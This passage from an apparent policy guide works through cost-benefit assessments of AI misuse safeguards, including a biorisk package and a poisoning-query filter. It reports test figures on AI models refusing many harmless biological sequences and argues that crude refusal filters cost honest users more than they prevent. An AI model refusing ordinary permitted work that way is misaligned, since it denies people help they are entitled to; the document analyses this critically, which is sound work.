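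One way to apply robust decision-making is to compare regret, which is how much more an option costs than the best option would in the same circumstances. The largest possible regret is £30 million with no new measure, £15 million with vetting and £7 million with the filter, so the filter is the best choice by this test. Sunstein's principle would also count against doing nothing if the damage were catastrophic and nobody could defend the 6% figure. The choice between the filter and vetting would then depend on their costs and on whether vetting would shut out people who need the model for defence.

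If the 6% is well supported, expected value is the best guide. If it is a guess, the filter makes more sense. On the central estimate, the filter costs only £500,000 a year more than doing nothing, and it becomes cheaper once the chance that the misuse is feasible exceeds 8%. Maximin is hard to defend as a general rule because anyone can defeat it by inventing a worse outcome, as the mugger does.

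### What it is worth to find out

The developer in the example could also study whether the attack is feasible. The value of a study is the amount by which it improves the decision:

**Value of information = expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost of choosing after the result**

Without a study, the best choice costs £3 million a year. With a perfectly reliable study, the developer would do nothing if the attack were infeasible and vet its customers if it were feasible, at an expected cost of 6% × £20 million, or £1.2 million a year. The study is therefore worth up to £1.8 million for each year its result stays valid. A real study is worth less because it can be wrong. Any study is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. If the filter cost £30 million a year and vetting £60 million, for example, doing nothing would be cheapest whether or not the attack were feasible.

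Asteroid surveys show how much observation alone can reduce an estimated risk. They replace an average risk from unknown objects with knowledge of particular orbits. If astronomers find 90% of the asteroids of a certain size and none is on course to hit Earth, the estimated risk from that group falls by about 90%. Astronomers have already found most of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and none is known to be on course to hit Earth in the next century.

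Smaller asteroids are harder to find. According to Chevalier, Congress told NASA in 2005 to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but initially provided little money. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, including a successful 2022 test of deflecting an asteroid. In February 2025, the estimated chance of Earth being hit by 2024 YR4, an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, peaked at 3%. Later that month, scientists announced it was no longer a threat.

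Studies of AI misuse rarely settle a question as well as studies of asteroids do. An asteroid's orbit is predictable and observing it doesn't change it, whereas attackers adapt and developers release new models. A finding that an attack is infeasible may therefore be out of date within six months, which limits its usefulness.

### When to study first and when to act

Waiting for a study is most valuable when the alternative is irreversible. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. Suppose the developer in the example could gain £2 million by publishing its model's weights now instead of after a six-month study. If the attack then turned out to be feasible, the developer could no longer restrict the model to vetted customers, and the yearly cost would be £50 million instead of £20 million.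 The extra cost over three years would be £90 million, or £5.4 million after allowing for the 6% chance that the attack is feasible. After subtracting the £2 million gain, waiting is better as long as the study costs less than £3.4 million.

Studying before paying for a mitigation is better than acting immediately when:

- at least one plausible result would change the decision;
- the result will arrive while the decision-maker can still act on it;
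- the study costs less than the improvement it is likely to bring;
- the expected harm during the wait is small, or a temporary measure can reduce it.

Waiting can also mean losing the chance to act. Stockpiling masks, for example, does little good once an epidemic has begun. A restriction on a leading model may be useful only for the few months before a downloadable model catches up, so a year-long study would finish too late. Clear evidence that some attacks are feasible might not appear until one causes a catastrophe.

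Decision-makers can often use a reversible measure while they gather more evidence. In the example, running the filter during a six-month study would cost £1 million, and the developer could switch it off if the result were reassuring. Releasing a model to a few vetted customers first works similarly, and can also reveal dangers that appear only in use. Before the study begins, the decision-maker should set a date for the decision and write down which results would lead to action, because otherwise each inconclusive result becomes a reason for another study.

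## A full assessment worked through with numbers

This assessment uses the scenario Righetti modelled, in which one to five people acting alone release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. A government is considering the package of measures from the safeguards study: closed weights for the most capable AI models, protection against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers. The time window is 2027, and the models are on sale to the public with no safeguards beyond today's.

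Whether AI makes the attack feasible is unresolved. The first calculation therefore assumes that it does, and later ones relax that assumption.

### The inputs

Each input is labelled published, elicited or assumed. Published figures come from a documented analysis, elicited figures from a survey of experts, and assumed figures from the assessor alone. A published figure can still depend heavily on judgement, as this one does.

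| Input | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Loss AI would add if it passed two capability tests | $100 billion a year | Published |
| Rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic in that case | 0.85 percentage points | Published |
| Chance that AI passes both tests | 100% | Assumed |
| Share of the added risk that the package removes | 89% | Elicited |
| Cost of the package, including lost legitimate use | $500 million a year | Assumed |

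Righetti multiplied 12,000 added deaths a year by FEMA's value of $8.75 million per death and rounded the result to $100 billion. This estimate leaves out illness and economic damage, and it applies only if AI passes both of Righetti's tests. Science graduates must show a gain of 10 percentage points in the laboratory trial, and AI-assisted attack plans must average 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 in a 2023 study.

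The 89% comes from the median answers the Forecasting Research Institute collected, in which AI adds 0.95 percentage points and the package removes 0.85 of them.

The two sources define the harm differently. Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by very small groups. The safeguards study counts any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, so it also covers attacks by states and, as Righetti reads it, laboratory accidents. The study also considers a more capable AI, one that helps half of non-experts with a key laboratory step. Multiplying the two figures assumes that the package would work equally well in both situations. This assumption has some support, because the experts also considered an AI that helped only 10% of non-experts, and the package again brought the risk back close to the baseline.

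### The first result

The package costs $500 million and prevents 89% of $100 billion in harm, or about $89 billion a year. The benefit is nearly 180 times the cost.

The break-even probability takes one more step. If a rise of 0.85 percentage points adds $100 billion of expected loss, each additional epidemic costs about $11.8 trillion. The package averts 89% of that, or $10.5 trillion:

**Break-even rise in yearly probability = $500 million ÷ $10.5 trillion ≈ 1 in 21,000**

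The $11.8 trillion comes from the medians of Righetti's simulations, so it is equivalent to about 1.3 million deaths. Using the model's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic instead lowers the break-even rise to about 1 in 39,000.

The median forecaster surveyed by Parry and colleagues put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.2% after seeing the results of Active Site's trial. A rise of 1 in 21,000 is about a fortieth of that. Someone who accepts the 0.2% and attributes a tenth of it to AI should still buy the package.

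### Checking the cost and the effect

A ratio of nearly 180 to 1 suggests that a cost is missing. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), commissioned by the funder Sentinel Bio, estimates that compulsory screening would cost the EU an average of €660 million a year, with a 90% interval from €150 million to €1.7 billion. That average covers only one of the three measures, in one region, and already exceeds the $500 million assumed for the whole package.

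Nearly half of the cost RAND estimates comes from legitimate research being delayed, abandoned or moved abroad. RAND expects suppliers to wrongly reject only 0.01–0.11% of the orders they screen, but it also expects higher prices and paperwork to reduce orders in the EU by 0.6%. It puts the loss from each lost order at about €1,000. RAND's cost estimates may be too high, since it assumes that checking a flagged order costs €100, while some companies report that checking a customer costs $20.

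This assessment has no comparable estimate for the closed-weights rule, which could be the most expensive part of the package because many companies and researchers build on models they can download. It is therefore safer to test a total cost of $5 billion a year than $500 million, and at $5 billion the package would still return 18 times its cost.

RAND also estimates a lower effectiveness, with compulsory EU screening stopping 35% of attacks and most of the rest succeeding through foreign suppliers. The 89% figure is for a case where all major economies require screening, which no single government can arrange. At 35%, the benefit falls to $35 billion.

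RAND values EU screening at about €6 of avoided loss for every €1 spent. (Its summary gives an average net benefit of €4.6 billion a year, but its detailed table gives that figure for 2036 only and a ten-year average of €3.5 billion.) Even this lower ratio may be too high. Most of the benefit comes from preventing pandemics as harmful as COVID-19, which killed about 15 million people. RAND based the probability of such pandemics on the safeguards study, which counted any epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. If the average epidemic killed 2.5 million, as in Righetti's model, the benefit of EU screening would fall by about five sixths and roughly equal the cost of screening.

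### A sceptic's inputs

The easiest assumption to challenge is that AI passes both tests. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what share of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site's trial were repeated with 2026 models. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%, rising to 8% to 15% for 2030. In the original trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the tasks, so most forecasters didn't expect a gain of 10 percentage points soon. The trial's participants and tasks differ from those in Righetti's test, but a sceptic could reasonably put the chance that AI passes both tests in 2027 at 10%.

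Righetti gives a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion for the added loss. A sceptic who takes the bottom of that range and multiplies it by 10% gets $1 billion a year, a hundredth of the starting figure. The package then prevents $890 million of loss and still passes, with a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.8 to 1. This is a hard test because it uses the bottom of the range rather than an expected value.

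If the chance of passing both tests is 1%, the added loss is $100 million, a thousandth of the starting figure. The package prevents $89 million of that loss and costs 5.6 times that amount. It fails the plain net-benefit test and the test with a gross disproportion factor of 2, but passes with a factor of 10.

There is a case for each factor. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from 2 for low risks to the public, and an assessor who has divided the risk by a thousand presumably considers it low. But the added chance of an epidemic would be about 1 in 118,000 a year, close to the explosion rate in HSE's chemical plant example, where HSE considered a factor of up to 10. An epidemic would also kill far more people than the explosion.

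Lost legitimate use probably makes the package not worth adopting, because users' losses are subtracted from the benefit before the factor is applied. If users bear $44 million of the $500 million cost, or about 9%, the benefit falls from $89 million to $45 million, and the remaining $456 million of costs is slightly more than ten times that. RAND estimates that lost research alone accounts for far more than 9% of the cost.

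### Which assumption changes the verdict

HSE expects a company to vary its assumptions, particularly if it is using the analysis to argue against a measure. Varying them is also useful when arguing for one. For simplicity, the table assigns the whole cost to the companies and the government.

| Change to the starting inputs | Benefit per year | Cost per year | Plain test | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
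|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $89 billion | $500 million | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Added deaths halved, as Righetti's reviewers estimated | $45 billion | $500 million | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Package removes 35% of the added risk | $35 billion | $500 million | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Package costs ten times as much | $89 billion | $5 billion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Added risk is a hundredth | $890 million | $500 million | Pass | Pass | Pass |
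| Added risk is a hundredth and the package removes 35% | $350 million | $500 million | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Added risk is a hundredth and the package costs ten times as much | $890 million | $5 billion | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Added risk is a thousandth | $89 million | $500 million | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Added risk is a thousandth and the package costs ten times as much | $89 million | $5 billion | Fail | Fail | Fail |

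Only the added risk changes the verdict by itself. The package would still pass the plain test if any single input were too favourable by a factor of almost 180, but it would fail if three inputs were each too favourable by a factor of about six. Three errors of that size are quite possible here, so the first row looks safer than it is.

The table also shows when more research would be worthwhile. Suppose a government thinks the added risk is equally likely to be a hundredth or a thousandth of Righetti's figure. Adopting the package would gain $390 million a year in the first case and lose $411 million in the second, so doing nothing is slightly better on average. If a study could reveal which case was true, the government would adopt the package only in the first, for an average gain of $195 million a year. A new trial like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million, wouldn't settle the question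 completely, but it could be worth its cost even if it left much of the uncertainty unresolved.

### One developer acting alone

Now suppose a single developer is making the decision. Its safeguard averts only 5% of the added risk, because most of the attackers it blocks can use another company's model. The safeguard costs $50 million a year. Both figures are assumed.

With the starting inputs, the safeguard prevents $5 billion of loss a year, 100 times its cost. If the added risk is a hundredth as large, the safeguard breaks even, and if it is a thousandth as large, the safeguard costs ten times the loss it prevents. The 5% already allows for attackers who switch, so the developer shouldn't subtract them again.

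The availability of other models can justify a developer's decision not to add a second filter. If that filter cost $50 million and averted a further 0.01% of the added risk, it would prevent $10 million of loss, and the money would do more good elsewhere. The availability of other models doesn't justify removing the first safeguard, which is easily worth its cost unless the added risk is very small. Nor does it justify publishing the model's weights, since people blocked by other developers' safeguards could then use this model instead.

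The developer also has to show that the 5% is right. It should name the other models and provide evidence that they would help an attacker as much as its own. A company with the most capable model may have no real rival for several months, and during that time its safeguard could avert much more than 5%.

Even if each developer accurately estimates the risk it would avert by acting alone, their assessments can miss much of the benefit of acting together. If four developers would each avert 5% of the added risk alone, their assessments add up to 20%. If all four acted and DNA suppliers also screened orders, they might remove 89%. The four assessments omit the difference, which is worth $69 billion a year on the starting inputs.

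RAND found a similar gap in DNA screening. By 2036, voluntary guidance would produce about €242 million a year in benefits, about 4% of the €5.5 billion from a compulsory rule, partly because attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, add that a uniform rule lets suppliers compete on equal terms. A developer that relies on the 5% to limit its own spending should therefore support a rule that binds its competitors too. If it opposes one, it is partly responsible for how little it can achieve by acting alone.

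### A case that ends in "do not mitigate"

In the second, much less dramatic scenario, someone who wants to poison a person they know asks a chatbot which ordinary medicines or household products are harmful. The proposed measure is a filter that refuses questions about whether such products are toxic.

AI adds very little here, because the warnings are already on packaging and health websites. Suppose there are 50 such killings a year in the UK without the model, and the model raises that number by 0.1%, or one extra death every 20 years. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 per death, the marginal risk is £113,200 a year, so even a perfect filter would be worth no more than that.

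A real filter would be far from perfect. *BioFirewall* (2026) illustrates how crude refusals can be. It tested AI models on screening 200 biological sequences, of which 100 were stand-ins for toxins and 100 were harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, respectively. Screening sequences is itself a safety task, so these refusals hindered protection as well as research.

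The table uses those rates for the two versions of the filter, although the rates for questions about medicines could be different. It is also based on the assumptions that honest users ask 5 million such questions a year, worth 50p each, and that nine in ten blocked poisoners find the answer with a search engine.

| | Coarse filter | More precise filter |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoners' questions refused | 57% | 71% |
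| Honest questions refused | 37% | 18% |
| Harm prevented per year | £6,500 | £8,000 |
| Legitimate value lost per year | £925,000 | £450,000 |
| Running cost per year | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Net benefit per year | −£1,018,500 | −£542,000 |

No disproportion factor can justify either version, because the users' losses alone exceed the harm prevented. The table also leaves out parents asking about tablets their child has just swallowed. If refusals delayed treatment and caused even one extra death in 350 years, that would cancel the coarse filter's entire benefit.

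The verdict is also hard to change. Even if the model added ten times as much risk and no blocked poisoner looked elsewhere, the coarse filter would still fail. The more precise filter would pass under those assumptions, preventing about £804,000 of harm against £550,000 in costs and lost use. The developer should therefore reject the filter now and reconsider if police find cases in which a chatbot gave a poisoner information that a search would not have.

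Safety rules allow some safeguards to be rejected as too expensive. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1 million to prevent five members of staff from bruising their knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate. According to the UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance*, using consistent values for deaths and injuries should increase safety spending in some areas and curb it where the benefits don't justify the cost. A company that never rejects a proposed safeguard probably isn't comparing benefits with costs.

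### The decision record

A written record lets someone who took no part in the decision redo the calculation. The evidence should be dated so that they can also notice when the calculation has gone out of date. Dissenters should give the number they disagree with, since a later reader can't tell from "some members had concerns" which number was disputed. The conditions for reopening the decision should be events that an outsider could observe.

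The entries below are for the epidemic case. The verdict treats screening and the closed-weights rule separately because only screening has a published cost. Suppose screening and protection against bypassing it together cost $1 billion a year and remove 35% of the added risk. With a 10% chance that AI passes both tests, and Righetti's central figure for the loss if it does, they would prevent an expected $3.5 billion in losses a year. Screening also prevents some laboratory accidents, and HSE advises counting every risk that a measure reduces, including those it wasn't designed for.

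| Field | What to write | Entry for the epidemic case |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Actor, AI's contribution, target, minimum harm, time window, release condition, existing defences | One to five people without state backing; help with laboratory work and planning; any country; more than 10,000 deaths; 2027; models on public sale; today's safeguards |
| Evidence and its date | What each source tested or estimated, when, and whether it has expired | Righetti's risk model, 2025; safeguards survey, July 2025; RAND's screening costs, March 2026; Active Site's trial, ended August 2025 and now expired |
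| Ranges | Low and high values, each labelled published, elicited or assumed | Added loss if AI passes both tests: $10 billion to $1 trillion (published). Chance that it does: 1% to 100% (assumed). Share removed: 35% (published) to 89% (elicited). Cost: $500 million to $5 billion (assumed) |
| Measure | What it does, who pays, and who loses legitimate use | DNA screening, protection against bypassing, closed weights; paid for by suppliers, developers and government; some loss to researchers and to users of downloadable models |
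| Verdict | The decision, the test used and the break-even point | Adopt screening and protection against bypassing under the plain test. Postpone the closed-weights rule until someone has estimated its cost. The full package breaks even at a rise of 1 in 21,000 a year if it costs $500 million, or 1 in 2,100 if it costs $5 billion |
| Dissent | Who disagrees, about which input, and what value they would use | One assessor puts the chance that AI passes both tests at 1% and the loss at $10 billion, and would reject the whole package |
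| What would reopen the decision | Observable events and a fixed review date | A trial of current models finds a gain of 10 percentage points, or finds none; a downloadable model passes either test; screening costs twice the estimate; otherwise June 2027 |
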